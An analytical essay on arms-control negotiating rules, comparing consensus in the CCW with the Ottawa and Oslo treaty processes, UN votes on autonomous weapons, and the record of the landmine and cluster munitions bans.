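Suppose that five states will share a gain of 100 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. Before the talks, one of them binds itself, perhaps through a vote in its parliament, to accept no less than 40. If agreement requires unanimity, the other four do best to give in, because they can still share 60, or 15 each. Every state therefore has a reason to commit first. If all five make the same commitment, their demands add up to 200, and they cannot agree until some of them find a way out of their commitments.

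If agreement needs only four of the five states, the others leave out the state that demands 40 and take 25 each. If two states make such demands, the other three need only one of them and will choose the one that asks for less, so each has to try to ask for less than the other. Committing in advance to a high demand therefore no longer helps a state.

The economists Topi Miettinen and Christoph Vanberg proved a general version of this result. In their model, players divide a fixed sum over repeated rounds of proposals, and each can first try to commit to refusing any offer below a threshold. Commitments collapse with a given probability. Under unanimity there can be several equilibria, which differ in how many commitments must collapse before the players agree. The slowest equilibrium always exists, and its delay grows with the number of players. Any lesser majority rule, even one that requires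 all but one player to agree, removes the reward for refusing, so in the only equilibrium nobody tries to commit and the players agree at once.

Ministers in the Council of the European Union can decide many matters by qualified majority, yet they adopt most of them by consensus. To explain why, the political scientist Frank Häge built a computer simulation in which each government tries to join a group large enough to block a proposal, so that the others cannot ignore its wishes. These groups grow as governments accommodate one another, and they often end up including everyone. In this account, consensus is a by-product of governments' fear of losing a vote. The simulation's consensus rates came close to the real ones. It also predicted that a higher voting threshold would produce larger winning coalitions, while additional member states would make no difference.

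The 1995 NPT conference had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. A majority of the parties could settle the question, and Canada had recruited more than half of them to co-sponsor an indefinite extension. Opponents knew they would lose a vote, so they bargained for commitments on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East. The conference then extended the treaty without a vote.

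The failures of 2015 and 2022 show the limits of this effect. The rules allowed a vote at those conferences too, but nobody expected the president to call one, so a state could refuse to compromise without the risk of being outvoted.

Both models make assumptions that often fail in arms control. Miettinen and Vanberg assume that every player wants a share of the gain and loses from delay, while a blocker may want no agreement at all. Other states can still outvote such a blocker, but the prospect of a vote will not make it bargain. In Häge's model, governments fear defeat because EU law binds the losers, whereas a state that loses a vote on a treaty can stay out of it.

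The other states may also do worse if the blocker stays out. Suppose that the agreement is worth only 50 without the state demanding 40. The other four then get 12.5 each, less than the 15 they would get by meeting its demand. They gain by leaving it out only if the agreement would still be worth more than 60, which means that its absence must reduce the agreement's value by less than the 40 it demands. A voting rule therefore gives a majority leverage mainly over states it can do without, and rather little over a state whose participation is the main purpose of the agreement.

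### The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly, normally in December.

| Year | First Committee (for, against) | Full Assembly (for, against) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5 | 152, 4 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161, 3 | 166, 3 | Two days of informal talks in New York |
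| 2025 | 156, 5 | 164, 6 | That the CCW finish its elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5 | Usually votes in December | That the CCW negotiate an instrument |

The opposition has changed more than the majority. In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the draft resolution, and China, Israel and Iran were among the eight that abstained, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* by CADE, an alliance of civil society groups. By October 2026, the United States and Israel had joined the opponents.

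The United States also turned against a related resolution on military uses of AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for the resolution in 2024 but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against it in 2025, because it saw the resolution as a first step towards global governance of military AI.

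The Assembly's requests have grown from a report to negotiations, and the majority supporting them has not shrunk. But in 2025 and 2026 the Assembly addressed its main request to the CCW, where Russia can block it. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* describes how states that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW pushed hard to limit the only talks the Assembly organised itself, which lasted just two days. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries, about half the UN's membership, attended those talks in May 2025.

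Supporters of a treaty therefore have more votes than the 113 that launched the nuclear ban negotiations, but they have never asked the Assembly to launch negotiations on their own treaty. Many of the 163 might say no, at least until the CCW's new mandate runs out in 2028. According to Rauf, quoted by Deen, the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to leave the CCW if it remains blocked, but he expects them to judge its work in 2027 and 2028 first.

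The General Assembly could do for autonomous weapons roughly what it did for the arms trade in December 2012. In October 2027 the First Committee could vote to convene a conference in 2029, under the Assembly's rules, unless the CCW had adopted a protocol by then. The expert group would still decide by consensus, but Russia and the United States could no longer assume that blocking its report would end the matter.

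## Leaving the forum: the Ottawa and Oslo processes step by step

Willing states can also negotiate a treaty in a standalone process, outside any existing forum and under rules they choose. Governments that had lost patience with the CCW have done so twice. The Ottawa process led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The Oslo process led to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets and shells that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives over a wide area.

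The names are easy to confuse because the landmine negotiators also finished their work in Oslo. Ebo and Prizeman illustrate the Oslo process by describing that landmine conference. They also date the CCW's first review conference to 1980, the year of the convention. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which compares the two processes in detail, dates it to 1994 and 1995. The conference in fact opened in Vienna in September 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996, the date in the amended landmine protocol's title.

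### Two failed review conferences

Landmines were claiming about 25,000 victims a year in the mid-1990s, according to a figure that Austria's ambassador gave in Geneva (Johnson 1997, *Agenda But No Work at the CD*). More than 40 states already wanted a total ban when the CCW's parties met to revise their landmine protocol, but the revision needed consensus. The amended protocol banned anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find and required mines laid outside fenced and marked areas to destroy or deactivate themselves, but armies could still use mines that met these rules.

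As the conference closed, Canada's delegation announced that it would host a meeting of states that favoured a ban, which took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Human Rights Watch writes that 75 pro-ban states attended, but this figure includes observers. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, list 50 full participants and 24 observers. The observers included Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, which did not support a ban.

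In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby, who later took part in the negotiations on behalf of the Red Cross, recall that the invitation surprised the governments in the room. Only about 50 had publicly backed a comprehensive ban, and many diplomats thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement they could get.

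The CCW failed on cluster munitions ten years later. Israel had used the weapons heavily in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and that November several states asked the third review conference to open negotiations on a protocol. Others refused, and the conference agreed only to further expert discussions. On the last day, 17 November, Norway announced that it would start its own process.

Both processes had a deadline before they had an agreed text, so delay hurt the governments it usually helps. Once Axworthy had named a signing date, a sceptical government that stalled lost chances to change the treaty.

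### The steps side by side

| | Ottawa process | Oslo process |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that set it off | CCW's first review conference, 1995–96 | CCW's third review conference, 2006 |
| Who announced it | Canada, 5 October 1996 | Norway, 17 November 2006 |
| Core group | Canada, with Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland, among others | Norway, with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru |
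| Declaration required for full participation in the final talks | Brussels Declaration, June 1997 | Wellington Declaration, February 2008 |
| Main meetings | Ottawa, Vienna, Bonn, Brussels, Oslo | Oslo, Lima, Vienna, Wellington, Dublin |
| Source of the draft | Austria | The core group |
| Fallback if consensus failed | Two-thirds vote, never used | Two-thirds vote, never used |
| Adopted | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 |
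| Opened for signature | 3 December 1997 | 3 December 2008 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 |
| In force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |

The durations usually given for the two processes, 14 months for Ottawa and 15 for Oslo, measure different things. The 14 months run from Axworthy's speech to the signing ceremony, while the 15 months run from the first Oslo conference in February 2007 to the adoption of the text in Dublin. From announcement to adoption, the landmine treaty took less than 12 months and the cluster munitions treaty about 18, both very fast for arms control.

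The core group is the small set of states that organises such a process and drafts its texts. Its members also pay for much of it, since the UN's regular budget does not cover a conference that no UN body has convened. Norway set up a fund so that poorer states could send delegates to the cluster munitions talks, and the UN Development Programme helped run it. Regional spread within the group also matters, because a government in southern Africa or Latin America can bring in its neighbours more easily than Canada or Norway can.

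### A declaration at the door

Belgium hosted the last big meeting before the landmine negotiations, from 24 to 27 June 1997. Counts of attending states range from 154 (the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*) to 156 (Maslen and Herby). Belgium had circulated a one-page declaration well in advance. The states that signed it welcomed the conference Norway had called for September, sent it Austria's draft treaty, and affirmed their aim of signing a ban in Ottawa before the end of the year.

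André Mernier, the Belgian ambassador who ran the meeting, had set his "credibility level" at 45 signatures. The declaration had 79 on the third morning and 97 by the end, according to the closing documents in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat* (1997). Mernier said it fixed the negotiations' objectives, basis and deadline.

In the CCW, states negotiate each of these points as a separate decision, and any one state can block it. In the Ottawa process, each government settled them for itself by choosing whether to sign the declaration. Only states that had supported the declaration could participate fully and vote in Oslo. Others could attend as observers, alongside the Red Cross and the campaign groups, so a state that opposed a ban could be present but could not block decisions. Nor could it block the rules of procedure at the start, because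 Norway had announced them at the end of the Brussels meeting and decisions needed at most a two-thirds vote.

The cluster munitions negotiators used the same device twice. At the first conference, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration that set the goal of a binding ban by the end of 2008. A year later, states had to endorse the Wellington Declaration before they could take part fully in the Dublin conference. That declaration repeated the goal and accepted a draft text as the basis for negotiation.

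The Brussels Declaration attracted many signatures partly because it covered so little. Maslen and Herby point out that it left out both help for mine victims and a duty to clear mines still in the ground. Belgium's foreign minister, Erik Derycke, said in his closing statement that many delegations wanted help for victims, and both subjects ended up in the treaty. If a sponsor had insisted on them in June, fewer states would probably have taken part in September.

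The declaration did not keep out everyone who wanted a weaker treaty. The United States had not signed in Brussels, but on 18 August it announced that it would be a full participant in Oslo. Australia and Japan were not among the 97 signatories either, and they also came to Oslo as participants. Venezuela had signed but wanted to keep the right to use mines in exceptional situations. A government could sign and still try to change the text later, so the declaration worked only in combination with the voting rule.

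The larger drawback of the Ottawa process was its limited membership. Velin (1997) counted 90 full participants and 32 observers in Oslo in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*. China, Russia and India, which had been central to the CCW talks two years earlier, were observers at most. One senior diplomat told Velin that the treaty's definition and its light verification "tells others to go away". But other delegates said China and Russia would sign no unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, so diluting the text to suit the United States would not have attracted them. Twenty-five years later, Human Rights Watch counted 33 states still outside the treaty, including China, Russia and India.

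Human Rights Watch argues that the cluster munitions talks reached beyond the organisers' circle, since more than half of the states that stockpiled the weapons took part, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. These are shares of countries, not of weapons, and the United States, Russia and China, which were among the largest holders, all stayed out.

### A draft without brackets

Austria circulated its first draft of a landmine treaty a few weeks after Axworthy's speech. It asked 111 governments for their views in Vienna in February 1997, issued a second draft on 14 March and had a third ready for the Brussels meeting. Austria never collected every proposal in a single document with the disputed words in square brackets, which the CCW did in November 2026. A government that disliked a sentence had to persuade either Austria or the other delegations in Oslo to change it.

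In a bracketed text, every alternative has equal standing until the last day, and one state can keep its brackets in place for as long as it likes. In a draft without brackets, the sponsors' wording stands unless somebody argues successfully against it. The conference rules at Dublin made this explicit by naming the core group's draft as the basic proposal for discussion. Until then, according to *Disarmament Machinery* (2010), from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, successive chairs had refined an informal text using their own judgement of where compromise was possible.

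The sponsors had a great deal of power under this method, but they did listen. In the landmine drafts that Maslen and Herby describe, the terms became easier for governments that accepted a ban but worried about carrying it out.

| | First Austrian draft | Second Austrian draft | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying stockpiles | 1 year, with one possible extra year | 3 years | 4 years |
| Clearing laid mines | 5 years, with two possible extra years | 10 years for marked minefields, no deadline elsewhere | 10 years for all mined areas, with extensions of up to 10 years at a time |
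| What counts as an anti-personnel mine | A mine "primarily designed" to be set off by a person | "Primarily" removed | "Primarily" stays out |

The change in the last row made the definition stricter. With "primarily" in the definition, a government could have kept a mine by claiming that it had some other main purpose. Austria replaced the word with a narrower exemption for anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that go off when somebody tampers with them.

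Delegations still tabled at least 57 amendments in Oslo, and some of the disagreements were serious. Germany wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, while Mexico thought a humanitarian treaty needed almost none. The delegations settled on annual reports by each government and fact-finding missions that a majority of the parties can authorise. But nobody with a vote could reopen the question of whether there should be a ban.

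### A vote that nobody called

Norway took the voting rule from the conference that wrote the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. If consensus was impossible, two-thirds of the participants present and voting could decide a matter of substance. South Africa's ambassador Jacob Selebi, who chaired the Oslo conference, told Velin that it had never voted. He and the colleagues who helped him settle particular articles judged what the majority view was and moved on.

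The rule still had an effect, because changing the draft took 60 votes if all 90 participants voted, and 31 votes could stop a change. Velin reports that the African states formed a large enough bloc to prevent concessions to the United States. Her list names 26 of them, so they needed five more votes, which Mexico, Norway and others could supply. Many of the African states, especially Angola and Mozambique, had mines in their own fields and wanted no exceptions.

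The same arithmetic could have worked against the treaty, since any 31 participants could have voted down the final text. Opponents might have gathered those votes if the conference had been open on equal terms to every state that had come to Brussels. But the entry declaration had limited voting to governments that said they wanted a ban, so the sceptics had reason to fear a vote.

### Campaign groups in the room

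The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, was an official observer in Oslo. It could speak but not vote, and it lost some arguments, including one for a fixed limit on the number of mines armies may keep to train deminers. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each put a member of a non-governmental group on their national delegation, and some of them represented their governments in negotiating the article on victim assistance and mine clearance. Velin calls this extremely unusual in arms control.

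In the cluster munitions talks, campaigners could speak at plenary sessions and in working groups, but they could not propose formal amendments or take part in adopting the text. Dozens of people injured by mines and cluster munitions also attended and lobbied delegates. Delegations find it harder to defend a loophole as a technical matter when people injured by the weapon are in the room.

The organisers wrote the rules, so they could let campaigners take part this fully. Nobody could hold up a conference over a speaking slot for campaign groups, as Russia held up the CCW over observers in 2026. Human Rights Watch belonged to both campaigns and naturally rates the campaigners' contribution highly, but it also quotes a critic who thought they had a large role, an American negotiator who complained that campaigners had "virtually equal status" and called the landmine talks "a free for all".

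### What the United States asked for in Oslo

Arms Control Today's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reported that many governments and leading campaign groups that supported the ban did not want the United States in Oslo if it intended to change the substance of the Austrian draft. The United States attended and sought such changes.

The United States changed the form of its demands during the conference, but by Velin's account their substance stayed the same. It wanted to keep using anti-personnel mines in Korea, where it helps defend the South, and to keep a type of pack that scatters anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines, which stop soldiers on foot from removing the anti-tank mines. It also wanted a right to withdraw if it came under attack, and was interested in a long delay before the rules applied.

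For Korea, the United States proposed an exemption for activities in support of a UN military command where an armistice was in force, a condition that only Korea met. The draft treaty allowed anti-handling devices, so for the mixed packs the United States proposed counting an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine as one. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the US demands.

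Late in the conference Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Clinton and suggested that he drop every US demand except the delay. The landmine campaign and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced the idea. Delegates discussed a general transition period, but the United States did not think the version on offer was enough to let it join early. It withdrew on the last working day to avoid a vote it knew it would lose.

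The treaty's withdrawal terms were slightly worse for the United States than those in Austria's first draft. The draft would have let a state leave with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Under the final text, a state must wait six months, and if it is in an armed conflict at the end of that period, it stays bound until the conflict ends.

In the CCW, the United States could have won some concession with a single objection, but in Oslo it had to convince the other states that its participation was worth an exception. It never promised to sign if it got only part of its list of demands, and the treaty lost its most powerful potential member. Keeping the United States would have meant accepting that a government may use mines if it has a strong enough reason, and every mined country could have offered one.

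### What America's allies got in Dublin

The United States did not attend the final talks on cluster munitions in May 2008, but its allies did, and they raised a problem already familiar from the landmine treaty. That treaty forbids its parties to "assist" anyone in a banned activity, so a Canadian officer who planned an operation with American troops might break it if the Americans laid mines. To deal with this, Canada declared when it ratified the treaty that merely taking part in a UN operation alongside a state that uses mines did not count as assistance.

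In Dublin, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and other US allies secured Article 21, which lets a party take part in military operations with a state outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. The party still may not use, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use where it alone controls the choice of munition. In return, each party must encourage states outside the treaty to join and make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions.

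Campaign groups thought this was the treaty's worst flaw, because it could let an officer help plan an attack in which someone else uses a banned weapon. The wording is loose enough that the prohibition doesn't seem to cover a request that isn't express, or a choice of weapon that two armies share.

The allies succeeded where the United States had failed because most of them were prepared to sign and give up their own stocks if the clause went in. Under majority rule, states that will join on one condition have far more leverage than a state that will stay outside anyway, particularly when the willing states include several of the better-armed members of NATO. The United States thus got much of what it needed, because its allies could go on fighting beside it.

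### Back in the old forum

Each departure made the powers that had resisted a treaty more interested in negotiating one in an existing forum. In January 1997, three months after Axworthy's speech, President Clinton called for landmine negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament. Britain and France supported him, and Britain proposed negotiating in phases, starting with a ban on exports and transfers. The CCW's parties refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006, but in November 2007, with the Oslo process under way, they gave their experts a mandate to negotiate a proposal.

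In both processes, some supporters of a ban then used the consensus rule to stop or delay the rival talks.

#### Did Mexico block landmine talks in 1997?

The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Sixty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1997) shows that Finland asked the Conference to appoint a special coordinator to consult members on what it might do about landmines. Reuters overstated the proposal on 12 June 1997 when it reported that Mexico had vetoed a Western attempt to launch negotiations on a ban, in a story The Independent published as *Mexico blocks landmine ban* (1997).

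Mexico first objected on procedural grounds. Its ambassador, Antonio de Icaza, said that consultations the previous afternoon had found no consensus for taking a decision, and that nothing had changed overnight. Syria, China and Myanmar gave the same account. The British ambassador replied that the Conference would come to a halt if the president needed consensus before she could put a question, and the Dutch ambassador complained that members were now looking for consensus on how to establish consensus.

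In the same speech, de Icaza had given what was probably his real reason. Mexico belonged to the Ottawa core group, and he accused some delegations of playing "to the gallery" while trying to thwart other processes. If they cared about mines, he said, they could join the Ottawa process, ratify the amended protocol, or at least join the CCW. Chile, which wanted the coordinator, denied that it was trying to undermine anyone.

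Mexico's opposition to mine talks in the Conference suited Russia and China. Johnson had written that spring that they and several others wanted to keep their mines for as long as possible but were saying little, which left Mexico "carrying the burden" of open opposition. The deadlock also suited Canada, which wanted a ban. Canada told the Conference that it would not oppose talks that complemented the Ottawa process, but sources close to its government told Velin that it wanted deadlock in Geneva until the ban was ready.

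Mexico's objection held only until 26 June, when the president brought the decision back to the Conference and members appointed John Campbell of Australia as special coordinator. Mernier announced 79 signatures in Brussels the same day. By then a coordinator could probably do little harm to the Ottawa process. In September Campbell advised the Conference to wait until governments had signed the Ottawa treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *Deadlock Continues to Plague CD Through Final 1997 Session*. The Conference appointed a coordinator again in March 1998, with a view to banning exports, but never opened negotiations.

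Mexico, with help, blocked a decision on landmines in the Conference on Disarmament for some months, but it did not prevent a treaty there. The fear behind its tactics was reasonable. If talks had been under way in Geneva, a sizeable group of undecided governments could have used them as a reason not to go to Oslo without appearing to oppose a ban, and the Geneva talks might then have produced nothing for years.

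#### The CCW's draft protocol on cluster munitions, 2011

By 2011 the cluster munitions treaty was in force, and the CCW's experts had spent four years on a weaker text for states that would not join it. The draft banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could keep newer ones that had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, and could keep using many of those without one for up to 12 years. The United States was the main advocate, and Russia, China, India and Israel were among the states ready to negotiate on this basis.

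The United States argued that the protocol would bind the countries that held most of the world's stocks and did not intend to join the Oslo treaty, and that removing their oldest and least reliable weapons would save lives. This was a serious argument, since most of those countries are still free to use all their cluster munitions.

Opponents replied that states had never before adopted a weapons rule weaker than one in a treaty already in force. A government that used cluster munitions could have cited the new protocol as proof that its conduct was lawful and humane, and this would have weakened the stigma that the Oslo process had created. Austria, Mexico and Norway led the resistance, with support from campaign groups and the Red Cross. On 25 November 2011, the last day of the CCW's fourth review conference, Costa Rica read a statement on behalf of 50 states rejecting the draft. The conference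 dropped the draft for lack of consensus, and the CCW has not returned to the subject.

Fifty governments objected openly, many more than a forum needs to stop a decision. They had no reason to hide their objections, because they expected credit for them at home and from campaigners. They were also defending a treaty that already existed, and blockers with a good alternative like this can object openly because they lose nothing if the talks fail.

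When some states leave a forum to negotiate elsewhere, those that stay may start to produce a weaker text, which the departing states can block only if they have kept their seats. All the main sponsors of the Oslo treaty had remained parties to the CCW. Because they used the consensus rule themselves in 2011, it is awkward for them to condemn Russia merely for withholding consensus. A better complaint is about Russia's purpose, since in 2026 it was stopping other states from writing rules for themselves, whereas the 50 states in 2011 were refusing to lower a standard.

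### What both exits depended on

UNIDIR names two conditions behind the success of the processes: the weapons were notorious for harming civilians, and a critical mass of governments was sensitive to the campaigns against them. Other conditions also helped. The old forum had publicly tried and failed, so no government could be accused of leaving before giving consensus a chance. In each process, one foreign ministry was willing to risk its reputation on a deadline and fund a conference. The aim was also simple enough to state in one sentence, which made a ban on a stockpiled weapon easy to endorse in a one-page declaration.

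Several well-armed governments also had to change their position. In early 1997 Britain and France were backing talks in the Conference on Disarmament, but by June both had signed the Brussels Declaration, Britain a few weeks after a new government took office. If only states without mines had taken part, the participants would have had much less to give up.

Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned for mine victims, died the day before the Oslo conference opened. Maslen and Herby also list the media attention that followed among the reasons for the conference's success. They give much of the credit to Selebi, who finished the conference before its scheduled three weeks were up. A different chairman might have used the remaining days to look for a text that the United States could accept.

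### Calls to do it again for autonomous weapons

In 2022 Human Rights Watch proposed that governments leave the CCW a third time, to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. It argued that the CCW lacked a shared purpose and a deadline, relied on consensus and was becoming less open to observers, and that a new process should fix these problems. Governments could run the process themselves or ask the General Assembly to start one, as they had for the nuclear ban treaty. In February 2023, governments from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, without specifying a forum.

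The suggestion came up again two days before the 2026 review conference opened. Løvold reports that in a radio interview on 14 November, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties of 1997 and 2008. She said she would be very surprised if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. Norway had started the Oslo process almost exactly twenty years earlier, at the end of another CCW review conference.

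Some governments told Human Rights Watch privately that they did not want to be seen undermining talks they had spent years asking for. Human Rights Watch answered that the goal matters more than the forum, and that the parties' own 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which does not make it the only one. This is legally correct, but the governments' worry is political. That worry has grown since November 2026 because the expert group has a new two-year mandate, and a government that left now would be walking out on a process it had just agreed to.

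Another objection is that a treaty from outside the UN would carry less authority. Human Rights Watch replies that the UN secretary-general is the official depositary of both earlier treaties and that governments have joined them at least as readily as the CCW. In 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties, the CCW 126 and the cluster munitions treaty 110, so the second claim holds only for the landmine treaty.

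The most serious objection to leaving the forum is that the states developing autonomous weapons would not take part. Human Rights Watch accepts that they might not, but expects a strong treaty to influence them anyway by making the worst of these weapons unacceptable. The earlier bans partly support this, but stigma works best on a weapon that people can recognise. An unexploded bomblet in a field is easy to identify, whereas a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one that a soldier steered, and the difference may be visible only in its software and records.

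A short entry declaration would also be harder to write for autonomous weapons. Most supporters want to prohibit some of them and regulate the others, so a declaration that promised only "prohibitions and regulations" would admit governments that disagree about which weapons to prohibit. A declaration precise enough to exclude sceptics would have to settle much of the definition before the negotiations began. And nobody can yet point to a toll of 25,000 victims a year from autonomous weapons. Maslen and Herby argued in 1998 that states should not need such a toll before they act on a new weapon, and cited the ban on blinding lasers as a hopeful sign. But the CCW adopted that ban by consensus, with the major powers taking part.

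Enough states support the expert group's text to move the talks out of the CCW. Mernier thought 45 states would make the landmine process credible, and Norway went ahead in Oslo with 46. Some of the 76 states that had backed the text by September 2026 would not leave the CCW, but about 50 would remain even if a third dropped out. But no foreign minister among them has yet invited the others to return on a fixed date to sign a treaty, as Axworthy did.

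## What the treaties made outside the forum changed

A government deciding whether to leave the CCW needs to know if a treaty without the military powers would change much. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have been in force since 1999 and 2010, long enough to check. Most of the figures come from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) and its companion reports, which the campaign coalitions behind the two treaties publish every year. The coalitions want the treaties to look successful, but their reports also describe violations by member states in detail.

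| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in 2022 | 164 | 110 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals so far | 5 | 1 |
| Recent use by a party | Ukraine; Thailand also accuses Cambodia | None confirmed |
| Recorded casualties, 2022 | 4,710 | 1,172 |
| Recorded casualties, 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| Recorded casualties, 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

The latest totals come from this year's reports, as cited in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, and by Human Rights Watch (2026). The landmine column counts victims of all mines and unexploded munitions, not only of the mines the treaty bans.

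### Stockpiles, land and use among the members

The destruction of stockpiles is the clearest result. By 2025, 94 parties to the landmine treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines. The parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions. A government that later changes its mind has to buy or build the weapons again, which takes time and attracts attention. The exceptions are Greece, which should have finished destroying its mines in 2008, and Ukraine, which should have finished in 2010 and last reported nearly 3.4 million still in store.

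Clearing land has gone more slowly. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 32 parties have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. But 26 of the 32 parties that still had a clearance deadline in 2025 had been at work for 20 years or more, and 13 asked for more time that year. Parties released about 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, but 80 per cent came from surveys that found no mines on suspect land. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025.

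The treaty accounts for only part of this work, because the United States, which never joined, was one of the three largest donors in 2024. When Washington froze its foreign aid in February 2025, clearance of cluster munitions suffered in several regions. The treaty mainly contributes the deadline and the duty to report publicly on progress.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yemen's was the only government in the landmine treaty confirmed to have broken the ban on use, in 2011. No party to the cluster munitions treaty is known to have used the weapons since the treaty was adopted in 2008.

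### Casualties

The figure of 25,000 landmine victims a year in the mid-1990s was an estimate, while the Monitor counts only recorded cases, so the number of victims has probably fallen less than a comparison with 6,929 suggests. The Monitor's count was lowest in 2013, at about 3,500, and has since roughly doubled.

Casualty counts are a poor measure of either treaty's effect because they depend so heavily on where wars are being fought. In 2024, Myanmar and Syria, both outside the landmine treaty, accounted for 3,044 of the 6,279 casualties. Improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves, caused 2,077. Factory-made antipersonnel mines, the weapon the negotiators had in mind in 1997, caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020.

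Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 casualty total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. This is plausible for Myanmar, whose army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began in 1999. In Syria, where casualties rose by more than half in 2025, the more likely cause is that after the Assad government fell, families returned to land mined years earlier.

Cluster munitions caused 1,063 casualties in 2025, 946 from attacks and 117 from bomblets left behind, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine, so most of the harm came from a war between two states that had not joined the treaty banning these weapons.

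### The case that stigma reaches outsiders

Supporters of the two treaties say a ban makes a weapon embarrassing to own, even for governments that never signed. The political scientist Adam Bower argues this at length about landmines in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017).

More than 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines. By 2025 the Landmine Monitor listed only 12 as producers, and four of the states that had stopped, Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, were outside the Mine Ban Treaty. Of the 31 states that had not joined the treaty, the Monitor found that only Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia had laid mines between mid-2024 and October 2025.

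States outside the treaty also talk as if the ban matters. The General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty, and from 1997 to 2022 no state voted against it, although between 16 and 23 abstained each time. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea say they support the treaty's humanitarian aims but have security needs that keep them out, which suggests they see something wrong with mines.

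Investors can spread the stigma too. From 2002, Norway's state oil fund refused to own shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering because the company made antipersonnel mines. Singapore has not joined the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, but in 2015 the company said it had stopped making both weapons.

### The case that the bans bind those who don't need the weapon

Sceptics reply that most of these governments gave up mines they hardly used. The states with the most dangerous borders, including India, Pakistan and the two Koreas, stayed out. American forces last laid mines in quantity in the Gulf War of 1991. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so stigma from the treaty cannot have caused the export ban.

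Treaties in general are hard to judge because governments may join only when they already mean to comply, and compliance will then look excellent even if the treaty changed nothing. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein studied an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions, using a statistical model that first estimated which governments were likely to accept it. Much of the apparent effect of joining then disappeared. Her method is hard to apply to the landmine treaty because few states are outside it, and few of those are at war in any year.

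A cruder test is possible with two countries that joined the landmine treaty but not the cluster munitions treaty. When the two weapons are compared within a given war, the government's need for weapons is roughly the same for both.

Ukraine had joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines but not the one banning cluster munitions. It used cluster munitions with little apology and received them openly from the United States from July 2023. American antipersonnel mines followed 16 months later, in November 2024. Ukraine told the other parties to the mine treaty in 2024 and 2025 that it was complying and was investigating possible use by its soldiers. Meanwhile, its soldiers were posting videos of drones dropping mines, and volunteers were raising money to print 10,000 of them. Membership seems to have delayed the use of mines and kept it partly hidden, but did not prevent it. The treaty may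 not explain the whole difference, since Ukraine wanted cluster shells partly because ordinary ones were running out, and American policy on mines was stricter.

The second case is Thailand, which used cluster munitions during its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia, according to Human Rights Watch. Thailand also accused Cambodia, another party to the landmine treaty, of laying mines that injured Thai soldiers, and invoked the treaty's procedure for demanding an explanation. Cambodia denied this and replied through the UN secretary-general. A mine expert who saw photographs of the mines thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Whoever is right, a party to the landmine treaty evidently still fears the consequences of being caught laying mines, while Thailand, which had never renounced cluster munitions, did not have the same fear about using them.

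### American policy

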